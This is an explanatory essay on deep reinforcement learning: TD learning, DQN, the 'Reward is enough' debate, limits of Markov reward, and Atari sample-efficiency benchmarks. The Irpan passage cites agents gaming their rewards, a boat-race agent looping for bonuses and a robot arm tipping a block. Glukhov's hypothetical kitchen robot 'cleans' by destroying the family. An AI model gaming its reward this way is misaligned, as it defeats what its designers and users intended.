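# Is deep reinforcement learning a dead end for understanding intelligence?

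## What deep reinforcement learning is, and what "dead end" could mean

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an artificial neural network learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that can represent points in a video game, a win or loss at chess, or a penalty when a simulated robot falls over. Nobody shows the network the right move. It tries an action and receives a reward, and a learning rule adjusts the network's weights so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play chess and Go better than any person, and neuroscientists use its equations to describe how animals learn. Its critics call it a dead end for understanding intelligence. Some are concerned with building intelligent machines and some with explaining brains, while others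 object to the idea of reward itself.

### Agents, rewards and values

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, starts with an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position on a board or a set of readings from a robot's sensors, and takes an action. It then receives a reward and enters a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which often gives probabilities, such as an 80% chance of going left in a particular state. The usual mathematics also assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

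This differs from supervised learning, the method behind most image classifiers, in which every training example comes with the correct answer. A reward indicates how good the agent's action was, but not whether a better one existed. To find out, the agent has to try other actions, which can mean giving up some reward. The reward may also arrive long after the action that led to it, so the agent has to work out which of many earlier actions was responsible.

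Most of the theory gives later rewards less weight. The discounted return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the next reward and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at r₂ adds 0.81 to the return. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives three interpretations of γ. The agent may value earlier rewards more, the task may have a fixed probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step, or discounting may be only a way to reduce noise in learning. Jensen considers the last interpretation closest to practice, because researchers usually evaluate trained agents without discounting.

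The value of a state, written V(s), is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. A state can bring no reward and still have a high value because states with high rewards regularly follow it. The environment provides rewards directly, but the agent must estimate values from experience. Most of the algorithms in Sutton and Barto's book are ways of doing that efficiently.

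### Learning before the reward arrives

An agent could wait for the end of a game and then correct its estimates. Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait. If the estimates are right, the value of a state equals, on average, the reward that comes next plus the discounted value of the state after it. Any gap between the two sides is the TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the current state, r is the reward the agent receives on leaving it, and s′ is the next state. The agent then moves its old estimate slightly towards the better-informed one, V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, where α (alpha) is the learning rate.

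If V(s) = 0.5, r = 0, V(s′) = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the new V(s) is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.54. The estimate rises even though the agent received no reward on this step, because the next state was better than it had expected. If the same step happens again, the error is 0.36 and the estimate rises to 0.576. With further repetition it approaches 0.9, where the error is zero. The state before s also begins to gain value, so value spreads backwards from a reward to the events that predict it. Jensen simulates this in a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. Early in training the error occurs at the goal, and later it shifts to progressively earlier steps. Dopamine neurons in animals show a similar backward shift.

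The rule comes from the psychology of animal learning. Edward Thorndike, who studied cats escaping from puzzle boxes, stated his law of effect in 1911. It says that animals become more likely to repeat responses followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat those followed by discomfort. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner gave a formula for Pavlovian conditioning in which the strength of an association changes in proportion to the difference between the outcome and what all the cues present had together predicted. An animal that already expects food after a tone therefore learns little about a light that comes on with it. Their formula treats each trial as a single unit. Around 1980 Sutton and Barto extended the idea to continuous time by letting changes in prediction, as well as outcomes, drive learning. In 1989 Chris Watkins combined this work with the mathematics of optimal control,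 which Richard Bellman and others had developed in the 1950s without reference to animals. Because Sutton and Barto designed their rule with conditioning experiments in mind, its fit to such experiments is weaker support than a fit to data that played no part in its design.

### From tables to deep networks

An agent can use V(s) to choose actions only if it also knows where each action leads. Watkins's method, Q-learning, removes this requirement by storing a value, Q(s, a), for every pair of state and action. The error has the same form as before, with the value of the best next action replacing the value of the next state: δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a). The agent mostly takes the action with the highest Q but occasionally takes a random one, because without experimenting it may settle for the first tolerable option it finds.

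For a small maze, a table can hold these numbers, but backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and no player will ever see more than a tiny fraction of them. A deep neural network (many layers of simple units with adjustable connections) can replace the table. It takes a description of the state and outputs the values, and what it learns in one state carries over to similar states. DeepMind's DQN ("deep Q-network"), which matched professional testers on many Atari games in 2015, worked as follows.

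1. The network received recent screen images and put out one number for each joystick action, its estimate of Q.
2. The program usually took the action with the highest number, and sometimes a random one.
3. It stored the experience (state, action, reward, next state) in a large memory.
4. It drew a random batch of old experiences from that memory, computed the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) for each, and changed the network's weights slightly to bring its estimates nearer to the targets.
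5. To compute the targets it used a frozen copy of the network, which it refreshed at intervals.

Without the memory and the frozen copy, DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. Both were added to stabilize training. Successive screens are nearly identical, and training on them in order makes learning unstable, so DQN trains on random draws from memory. Without the frozen copy, every change to the network's weights would also shift its training target. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reported that performance deteriorated severely when the DQN team switched the memory off. DQN started from random weights and needed far more play than a human beginner does.

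Another family of methods adjusts the policy itself and, at least at first, does without values. Bhatia and Banerjee (2026), in *Watch a Brain Learn*, illustrate this with a simulated creature that has four neurons and three adjustable numbers. Before each try, the program changes the three numbers a little at random. If the creature then spends more time in the light than before, the program shifts the numbers in the direction of the change, and if it spends less, the program shifts them the other way. After 50 tries the creature meanders, after 500 it charges at the light and overshoots, and after 2,000 it follows the light and turns on the spot. With a reward for avoiding the light, the same procedure produces creatures that flee or freeze.

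Policy-gradient methods do this for networks with far more weights, and randomize the actions instead of the wiring. The network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples from those probabilities. At the end of the episode, the algorithm computes which change in the weights would have made the chosen actions more probable, and moves the weights in that direction by an amount proportional to the return. In symbols, the update follows the average of R × ∇ log π(a|s), where R is the return, π(a|s) is the policy's probability for the action, and ∇ gives the direction of steepest increase. The formula doesn't require a description of how the environment works. The estimates are very noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline, usually V(s), so that an action gains probability only if it turned out better than expected. The TD error measures this difference, and many modern systems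 train an actor, which holds the policy, alongside a critic, which learns values used to evaluate the actor's actions.

### Planning, and the price of experience

The methods so far are model-free, meaning the agent stores values or habits and doesn't predict what its actions will lead to. A model-based agent learns to predict the next state and reward, and uses those predictions to plan. Sutton and Barto contrast the two with an imaginary rat in a maze. A left turn at the start leads to a junction with goal boxes worth 0 and 4, and a right turn leads to a junction with boxes worth 2 and 3. After many runs, a model-free rat has learned a value for each turn, such as 4 for left at the start and 3 for right, and it takes the turn with the higher value. A model-based rat knows the layout and what the boxes contain, and finds the best route by comparing the possible ones.

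Suppose the experimenter cuts the best box from 4 to 1. The model-free rat has to run the maze, possibly many times, before the number it stores for the first turn reflects the loss. The model-based rat, once it has found out about the box, changes one entry in its model and turns right on the next run. Experiments suggest that real rats can do something similar. In 1929 Hugh Blodgett let rats wander a maze without food. When he put food in the goal box, they quickly caught up with rats that had found food there all along. They had apparently learned the layout without reward.

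Planning takes a lot of computation because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the depth of the search, and an animal fleeing a predator has little time to plan. Jensen describes several compromises, including Dyna, in which the agent replays remembered or imagined experience to train a model-free policy. MuZero, a DeepMind program for Atari, chess, shogi and Go, learns a model, searches ahead with it, and trains its network to imitate the search results. Because deep RL includes methods that plan, evidence that animals plan counts against model-free learning as a full account of animal behavior, but not against deep RL in general.

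Much of the argument is about sample efficiency, meaning how little experience of a task a learner needs to reach a given performance. Even the small TD example is slow by this standard. With α = 0.1, it takes about 35 visits to bring V(s) from 0.5 to within 0.01 of 0.9, and that is for a single state with a single successor. Setting α to 1 would do it in one visit, but in a noisy world the estimate would then jump with every chance outcome. A deep network that starts from random weights also has to learn what matters in the picture. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, notes that agents typically need billions of interactions to solve hard problems, which would take hundreds of years in the physical world, so the experience has to come from simulators. Jeen adds that the most popular explanation for the human advantage is that evolution has given people useful prior knowledge.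 If so, comparing a person with an untrained network measures both how fast each learns and how much each already knew.

The reinforcement learning formalism allows an agent to start with prior knowledge, and Sutton and Barto write that reinforcement learning "by no means entails a tabula rasa view of learning and intelligence". It therefore helps to distinguish between from-scratch deep RL, which starts with a randomly initialised network, and RL after pretraining, in which the network has first learned from large amounts of text, images or video. Jensen uses chatbots as an example. Training a language model from scratch by reward would be nearly impossible, but a model that has learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text can already distinguish between concepts, and rewards based on human judgements can then shape how it talks to people. In *Pioneering reinforcement learning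 researcher contemplates AI's future*, an interview with Barto, Brodsky also credits reinforcement learning with the reasoning abilities of today's language models.

RL after pretraining also has critics. *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*, an article in The Decoder, reports that Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in 2024 that reward based on human preferences is closer to a "vibe check" than to a real goal, and that hard problems need well-defined criteria for success. This criticism is about the source of the reward, so it would apply even if the method needed very little data.

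### Three claims inside "dead end"

A critic who calls deep RL a dead end may mean that training from scratch will not produce generally capable machines. This is a forecast about engineering, so the relevant evidence includes how much experience agents need, whether their skills survive a change in the task, and whether a robot could gather that much experience. Jeen's thesis gives reasons to take the forecast seriously. Few real problems come with an accurate simulator, and an agent trained in an approximate one tends to rely on its inaccuracies, so a small mismatch with reality can undo what it learned. An agent that started from random weights and learned a wide range of new tasks about as fast as a person would be strong evidence against the forecast. The success of language models is not such evidence, because their weights were no longer random when reinforcement learning began.

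A more sweeping claim is that reward maximisation is the wrong framework for intelligence, however the learning is done. This claim opposes the hypothesis of *Reward is Enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver and colleagues that Jeen quotes. *Reward is Enough* proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. Jensen raises the difficulty that nature provides no single reward. Food relieves hunger, water relieves thirst, and raising a family uses energy now for a benefit much later. Either an animal converts all of these into a single measure of value, or, as some neuroscientists suggest, a higher-level controller in the prefrontal cortex keeps changing which goal the animal pursues, and evolution, not reward within a lifetime, has shaped that controller. Atari scores hardly bear on this question, since even a very slow learner may be maximising reward.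 Theoretical argument and evidence about what living things actually pursue are more relevant.

Sutton and Barto point out that "reinforcement learning" names a problem, a class of methods for solving it, and the field that studies both, and that many confusions come from mixing up the problem with the methods. The forecast about machines concerns a method, while the attack on reward concerns the problem as a description of what intelligence is for.

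The remaining claim is that deep RL is a poor scientific model of brains and minds. The evidence comes from recordings of neurons, models fitted to people's choices, and comparisons of how people and machines learn over time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue that neuroscientists have relied too heavily on networks that classify images, and that deep RL offers a way to study learning, representation and decision-making together. Jensen shares much of this enthusiasm but doubts that biological circuits could carry out all the modifications that keep deep Q-learning stable, and notes that most of the work so far has used simple tasks, far from what animals face outside the laboratory. The claim may well be true of some parts of deep RL and not others. For example, the TD error could accurately describe what dopamine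 neurons signal even if a deep network trained from random weights is a bad model of how a child learns.

Any of these claims can hold without the others. Suppose the brain does run something like TD learning, but on circuits that evolution has given knowledge about objects, space and other animals. Training from scratch may then fail as engineering even though its central equation is right about brains. Or suppose simulators become fast and accurate enough for agents trained from scratch to become generally capable over billions of trials. The forecast about machines would then be wrong, but psychologists could still learn almost nothing from those agents about creatures that learn from a handful of examples. Jeen, for example, thinks existing methods need far too much data and break too easily, but that the framework captures something true about how people solve problems.

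## Theoretical arguments about whether maximising reward could produce intelligence

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that reward maximisation could account for most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence, from vision to conversation. All four authors, including Richard Sutton, worked at DeepMind. The paper relies on reasoning and earlier results and reports no new experiment, and most critics have replied the same way.

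### How the abilities would arise

The argument starts from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Silver and colleagues represent a goal as a reward to accumulate, and observe that even a simple reward is hard to get in a complicated world. A squirrel that only wants to keep its hunger down has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember where they are, and bluff about its hiding places so that other animals don't rob them. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, follow conversation to predict the next mess, and persuade young children to make less mess. The robot would learn language because understanding people helps it keep the kitchen clean, even though it isn't rewarded for understanding language.

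The same reasoning is meant to explain why each ability takes the form it does. For an animal, the harm from mistaking a crocodile for a log depends on whether the animal is walking or swimming, but an ordinary image classifier treats all its mistakes alike. A salesperson chooses words for their effect on a buyer, whereas a program trained to predict text learns how people have written. Social skill needs no separate goal, because other agents are part of the environment and an agent that anticipates them can get more reward. Knowledge has to be partly innate, since a newborn gazelle can't learn by trial and error to run from lions. The rest must be learned, because an animal might meet far more circumstances than it could be born prepared for.

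The main engineering example in "Reward is enough" is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier Go researchers had worked on openings, shape and endgames as separate problems, while AlphaZero learned them together and found new opening sequences. Go is much simpler than a squirrel's environment, as the paper acknowledges, so extending the claim from Go to animals depends on the paper's theoretical argument, not on AlphaZero's results.

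Sutton's older "reward hypothesis" is that every goal can be expressed as maximising a sum of rewards. Silver and colleagues, who don't need this to hold for every goal, claim that pursuing some such goal in a rich enough world requires the abilities associated with intelligence. They also conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error would acquire those abilities in practice. An objection can refute one of these ideas without refuting the others.

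Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, disputes the step from maximising reward to acquiring abilities. Glukhov, an AI researcher at JPMorgan, points out that the kitchen robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent this, its designer would have to add rules, which would come from human intelligence rather than from maximising reward. This is a good objection to the claim that cleanliness requires friendly social skills, because the robot may have an easier way to get the reward. It is a weaker objection to the whole hypothesis, since a robot able to overpower a household would need plenty of perception and planning. Which abilities arise depends on which ways of getting reward the environment allows, and the squirrel and robot examples assume that the easy ways are unavailable.

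### Behaviorism and economic man

Glukhov's larger charge is that the hypothesis revives two failed theories. One is the radical behaviorism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained animal and human behavior by genes and a history of reinforcement. Skinner's stimuli, responses and reinforcers correspond to the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues answer in one sentence that a reinforcement learning agent, unlike Skinner's organism, may build and use an internal state. Glukhov replies that Skinner never denied inner states but treated them as by-products of the history of reinforcement.

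Latent learning is the classic experimental evidence against reinforcement as the source of all learning. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik extended Hugh Blodgett's study of rats exploring without food. Hungry rats ran a maze with 14 choice points once a day. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and a third found none until the eleventh day. By the next day the third group made about as few errors as the rats that had always found food.

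A simple TD learner can't do this, because if all its values start at zero and no reward arrives, every TD error is zero and it learns nothing from ten days of exploration. After the first meal, the basic one-step method would carry value back only one choice point per run, so it would take about 14 runs for value to reach the start. A model-based agent can learn the layout during the unrewarded days and needs to find the food only once. Latent learning therefore counts against both Skinner's account and purely model-free learning. It also shows that animals can learn without reward, since the food only gave the rats a reason to use what they already knew.

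Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior* raised a problem that a better algorithm doesn't solve. Skinner had suggested that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the picture. Chomsky answered that the same person might have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or hung too low, and that Skinner could identify the stimulus only after hearing the response. Chomsky made a similar complaint about reinforcement, which in the laboratory means a food pellet that an experimenter can deliver or withhold. Skinner stretched the term to cover people who talk to themselves and writers whose readers may live centuries later, until it excluded nothing.

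Sutton discussed this with the psychologist Stephen Hanson in AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021). Hanson described a child who says "we go to the store", hears a parent correct it to "we went", and carries on as before, which makes it hard to say what the reward for learning grammar is. Sutton replied that behaviorists had forbidden talk of what happens inside the mind, while reinforcement learning researchers study exactly that. His reply answers the complaint about inner states, but not Chomsky's complaint that the theorist can always find a reinforcer afterwards.

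The other theory is *Homo economicus*, the economist's model of a person who rationally pursues wealth. Glukhov argues that it fails for inventors, whose expected gain is negligible or negative because the rest of society captures most of the benefit. It also fails for criminals, who usually earn less over their lifetimes than they would have from honest work. These cases show that people don't maximise money. A defender can reply that an inventor may value the work itself, or that people pursue their goals imperfectly because they have limited time and memory, which Silver and colleagues build into their definition of an agent. Both replies are reasonable, but a theorist who can add "a sense of calling" to the reward whenever money doesn't explain the behaviour is in the position Chomsky described.

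### What a single reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer could convey to an agent by reward alone. They proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, the standard kind, which does not depend on history.

In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction. The state is the square it stands on. Four policies are acceptable (always left, always right, always up, always down), and all others should score worse. Suppose the agent is in the middle square of a 3 × 3 grid. If it came from the left it should continue right, and if it came from below it should continue up. A Markov reward for moving up from that square is the same however the agent arrived, so it can't reward the agent for keeping the same direction.

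A case with two states and two actions shows the reason more exactly. Imagine an agent that alternates between a left room and a right room whatever it does, and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants different colors in the two rooms and doesn't mind which goes where. Because the reward ignores history, the agent's total is a part for its choice in the left room (L) plus a part for its choice in the right room (R):

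- the acceptable policies earn L(red) + R(blue) and L(blue) + R(red);
- the unacceptable policies earn L(red) + R(red) and L(blue) + R(blue).

The two acceptable policies together earn the same total reward as the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earns the highest possible total, M, the two unacceptable policies must also earn 2M between them. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too.

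Such cases are common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting no suitable reward existed for some of the sets. They also gave an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward for a given finite environment or reports that none exists.

The usual remedy is to enlarge the state. If the state includes the agent's last move, a reward of 1 for repeating that move captures the grid task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the impossibility proof, sets out the conditions a goal must meet for a Markov reward to capture it. The paper treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. A suitable reward exists if and only if the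 preferences satisfy five axioms.

Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: the preferences cover every pair of options.
- Transitivity: they never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing the same third possibility into both options doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: for any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

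The fifth axiom is new. If u(h) is the value of a history h, then adding a step t before it gives u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. An earlier step can therefore shrink the difference in value between two continuations but never reverse it. The button task breaks this axiom because blue is the better continuation after red, but red is better after blue.

Another difficulty is that a single reward cannot always represent several goals. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximising one number could produce learning and imitation, but not the full range of human social skill and language. Silver and colleagues had written that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but weighting cannot capture every preference. Suppose a delivery robot has three policies, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4,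 4) for speed and safety. With equal weights, the two extremes score 5 and the compromise scores 4, and any other weights raise the score of one of the extremes. No weighting selects the compromise, although a sensible owner might want it. Some rankings cannot be represented by any single number, such as one in which the smallest gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed.

Bowling and colleagues agree that scalar reward can't express a goal of that last kind, because it violates the continuity axiom. No gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. The disagreement is about whether intelligent agents have such goals. People who say that safety comes first still drive to the shops, which suggests that most real preferences allow trade-offs. Limits on average harm are harder to dismiss. Suppose a company wants as many deliveries as possible while keeping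 expected accidents below a ceiling. It rejects a fast plan that exceeds the ceiling and takes a slower one. If it instead mixes each plan half and half with a very safe third plan, both mixtures may fall under the ceiling, and the one containing the fast plan becomes the better choice. This reversal violates the independence axiom, yet regulators often set such limits. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which a Markovian reward can express tasks with several objectives, risk-averse tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

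Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours, and the brain values food more when the animal is hungry. This alone doesn't rule out a single reward, because hunger can be part of the state, and one reward function can give more reward for food when the animal is hungry. Their argument about changing priorities is stronger. An agent that receives only one combined reward can't easily tell how much each objective contributed, so it has to learn again when its priorities change. If it receives a separate reward for each objective, it can learn about all of them and switch almost immediately.

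These results mainly challenge the older hypothesis that reward can express every goal, and only weakly challenge the claim that pursuing some reward produces intelligence. Hunger might be enough to produce a clever squirrel even if no Markov reward can express the goal "keep going the way you were going". Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with a single reward might develop internal rewards for separate needs, as animals did through evolution, but argue that building these in directly is more practical.

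### From reinforcement learning tasks to general intelligence

Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, questions the inference from success at reinforcement learning tasks to general intelligence. Anyone could take part in a tournament of such tasks chosen in secret by the organisers, so in a thin sense people are reinforcement learning agents. But this implies only that a generally intelligent machine should be able to take part too, just as people's ability to play chess implies only that such a machine should be able to play chess.

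The inference would be sound if life were a reinforcement learning problem, with the world as the environment and pleasure and pain as the rewards. Alexander doubts that this is literally true. Silver and colleagues count the body as part of the environment, but the brain is part of the body, so it is unclear what the agent is. It is also unclear whether a person who touches a hot stove is punished when the signal starts at the fingertip, when it reaches the brain, or after the brain interprets it. Alexander thinks a list of abilities that reward can explain should be treated with caution, since Newton's physics predicted a great many experiments before relativity and quantum theory exposed its limits.

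As a test, Alexander proposes an ability missing from the list, designing reinforcement learning agents. People can do this, so a machine with general intelligence should be able to as well. In the proposed environment, the agent sees a number k and has k keystrokes to write the program for a "child" agent, along with a proof that the program is an agent. Its reward is the child's score on some measure of ability. Fixing k stops the parent agent from earning quick rewards by writing trivial children. Choosing the measure is difficult because the best-known candidate, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence measure, cannot be computed exactly.

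Silver and colleagues partly answer this, since they don't expect researchers to reward each ability in turn. In their example, an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects might end up quarrying, inventing new technology and founding a company. It might also build other agents if that brought in more pebbles. Alexander replies to this kind of argument by saying that a clever agent may find a way around any intermediate step the designer expected, much as Glukhov's robot finds a way around good manners. Nobody can prove in advance that an environment requires a particular skill. Today's language models help people design and train new models, but they were pretrained, so their abilities aren't evidence that reward alone would be enough.

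### What the hypothesis rules out

Any behavior maximises reward if the reward is defined as 1 whenever the agent does what that behavior prescribes and 0 otherwise. This is true of a squirrel, a chess champion or a stone that lies still. This result is consistent with the impossibility proof of Abel and colleagues, whose interesting cases involve several acceptable behaviors or a ranking of behaviors, not a single behavior. If a defender may choose the reward after seeing the behavior, the hypothesis does not rule out any behavior. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless".

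Sutton added to the worry in the AIhub interview when he said that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". If the claim is a definition, it can still be useful, but no experiment could count against it. The phrase "sufficiently powerful", which the four authors apply to their imagined agents, has a similar effect. If an agent never develops language, a defender can always say that it wasn't powerful enough or that its world wasn't rich enough.

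Silver and colleagues concede that a suitably chosen reward can induce any behavior, but they make the much stronger claim that abilities will arise that the reward doesn't specify, and that many different rewards will lead to similar abilities. This claim can be tested if researchers fix the reward beforehand. They could put agents with different simple rewards into the same rich world and see whether similar abilities appear. If agents kept failing to develop these abilities unless engineers tailored the reward to each one, that would count against the hypothesis. AlphaZero passes a small test of this sort, because its reward depended only on winning and losing.

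"Reward is enough" also argues that certain alternatives are not enough, a claim that is easier to check. The paper argues that prediction gives no principle for choosing actions, and that learning from a fixed collection of data mostly solves problems whose solutions are already largely in the data. If a system trained only on prediction went on to pursue unfamiliar goals successfully in unfamiliar environments, that would be evidence against this claim.

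### How much a reward can teach

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, made the best-known argument about learning speed in a 2016 lecture. He compared intelligence to a cake in which learning to predict one's sensory input is the cake itself, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. He based this on rough estimates of how much information each trial supplies, which were a few bits once in a while for a reward, ten to ten thousand bits for a label, and millions of bits for predicting future video frames.

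AlphaZero illustrates his point. A game of Go that ends in a win or a loss yields at most one bit of reward, or 0.005 bits per move over 200 moves. A single grey-scale image of 84 × 84 pixels, about the size DQN used, holds more than 56,000 bits in raw form. This comparison overstates the advantage of prediction, because neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other and much of the rest, such as the flicker of leaves, doesn't matter to the agent, but the gap is still very wide.

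Silver and colleagues reply that an agent doesn't have to learn from reward alone. Value learning turns rare rewards into feedback at every step, although the information about what is worth having still comes from those few rewards. A model-based agent can also learn by predicting its observations, and an agent can learn by watching others. With these additions, the dispute with LeCun is mostly about method. His argument counts heavily against learning everything from reward, but it hardly affects the idea that reward determines what the knowledge is for. In RL after pretraining, prediction likewise supplies most of the knowledge, and reward then shapes how it is used.

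Theorems can establish whether a reward exists that expresses a given goal, and whether some agent could in principle maximise it. They don't show that an agent in the natural world will learn to do so in a reasonable time. Suppose a door opens, giving a reward of 1, only after the correct sequence of 50 presses on two buttons, with no feedback along the way. The reward expresses the goal perfectly, and a very short program could collect it every time. But an agent that has to find the sequence by trial and error faces 2⁵⁰ possibilities, about 10¹⁵. Silver and colleagues accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments and offer no guarantee of sample efficiency. They conjecture that learning is easier in the natural world, where an agent can build on partial successes and regularities.

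TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* (2021) treats survival as the ultimate reward and natural selection as evidence that maximising reward can produce intelligence. Alexander objects that evolution rewards nobody, and that fitness can't be measured simply by counting offspring. A mutation that raises both fertility and sensitivity to heat can look successful for generations, until a heat wave kills every descendant. Even if selection does count as reward maximisation, it would be hard to repeat. TechTalks points out that a simulation starting with the first life on Earth, around four billion years ago, would need an enormous amount of computation. One starting with our ancestors of eight million years ago would be shorter, but its programmers would first have to reproduce a world of millions of species that had evolved together.

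## Benchmark evidence on how much experience deep reinforcement learning needs

For about a decade, researchers have mostly used games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, to measure how long an agent takes to learn from its reward. Every game keeps a score that can serve as the reward, and a computer can run the games much faster than a person plays them.

### The complaint as it stood in 2018

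DeepMind's DQN played 200 million frames of each Atari game, which is about 926 hours, or 39 days, at 60 frames a second. The network started again from random weights for every new game. Across 57 games, its median score never reached that of a human tester. Rainbow, a 2017 program that combined six improvements to DQN, reached that level after about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, whereas most people pick up these games within minutes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) lists this need for experience first among its many complaints.

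Simulated robots also learned slowly, needing between 100,000 and 10 million steps to master a movement, even though the simulator usually gave them the exact position and speed of every joint. Ordinary planning with access to the simulator produced comparable movements on 2012 hardware without any training. A standard search program with access to the Atari emulator outscored DQN. Irpan granted that these comparisons were unfair, because the planning and search programs had a perfect model of the task and the learning systems had none, but added that people who just want a task done may not care about fairness.

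Agents also found ways to earn reward without doing what the designer wanted. In a boat race, an agent earned more reward by repeatedly collecting bonus items than by finishing. A robot arm rewarded for the height of a block's bottom face learned to tip the block over. Training could also fail by chance. On the simple task of balancing a pendulum, three of Irpan's ten runs failed, although the runs differed only in their random numbers, and Irpan wrote that "a 30% failure rate counts as working."

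Irpan, who worked on robotics, didn't call deep RL a dead end. The essay lists several ways it might come to work, including learned models of the environment, learning signals other than the reward, and using reinforcement learning to fine-tune a network that has already learned something. Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new algorithms had tackled most of the problems Irpan listed.

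### Two hours of play

The Atari 100k test, which Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced, checks the complaint about experience directly. An agent gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. It repeats each action for four frames, so it sees 400,000 frames, or about 1.85 hours of play. DQN had 500 times as much. Researchers then rescale the agent's score so that random play counts as 0 and a human reference player as 100%:

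human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5, so an agent with 16.1 points is at 50%.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, a modified version of MuZero, which plans with a learned model. EfficientZero was the first program to pass 100% on average with two hours of play. Its mean score was 194% and its median was 109%, compared with a median of 23% for MuZero. DQN's scores on the same games were similar to EfficientZero's, but after 39 days of play.

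The most important change was self-prediction. MuZero trains its model only on rewards, values and choices of move, which carry little information. EfficientZero also predicts its internal description of the next screen, a list of at least several hundred numbers, and learns from the error when the screen arrives. Without self-prediction, the median score fell from 109% to 34%. This fits LeCun's argument about reward and prediction, since EfficientZero got most of its advantage from learning to predict upcoming screens.

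Two smaller changes made the model more useful. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each one, because the exact timing of a reward is hard to predict. In Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say in which frame the point will be scored. EfficientZero also relies less on the rewards in old recordings, which come from a time when the agent played worse, and estimates the remaining reward with a new search by the current agent.

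*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes a model-free program, BBF, that reached similar scores without search. BBF uses a much larger network and updates it eight times per action, whereas DQN made one update every four actions. Both choices normally hurt performance, because a network that trains hard on its first few minutes of play fits them too closely and then learns poorly from what comes later. When the team enlarged the network of an earlier program, its scores collapsed. To avoid this, BBF resets its last layers to random weights every 40,000 updates and moves the earlier ones halfway towards random. It keeps its recordings of past play, so the network can relearn from all of them at once. BBF also uses self-prediction, and its performance dropped substantially without it.

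*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) returned to planning. Its search considers fewer moves than EfficientZero's and also supplies the value estimates for old recordings. The table gives scores on the 26 games.

| Program | Play per game | Main source of the gain | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 926 hours | – | 220% | 96% |
| MuZero | 1.85 hours | learned model and search | 56% | 23% |
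| EfficientZero (2021) | 1.85 hours | self-prediction added to MuZero | 194% | 109% |
| BBF (2023) | 1.85 hours | large network, frequent updates, resets | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 1.85 hours | cheaper search, better value estimates | 243% | 129% |

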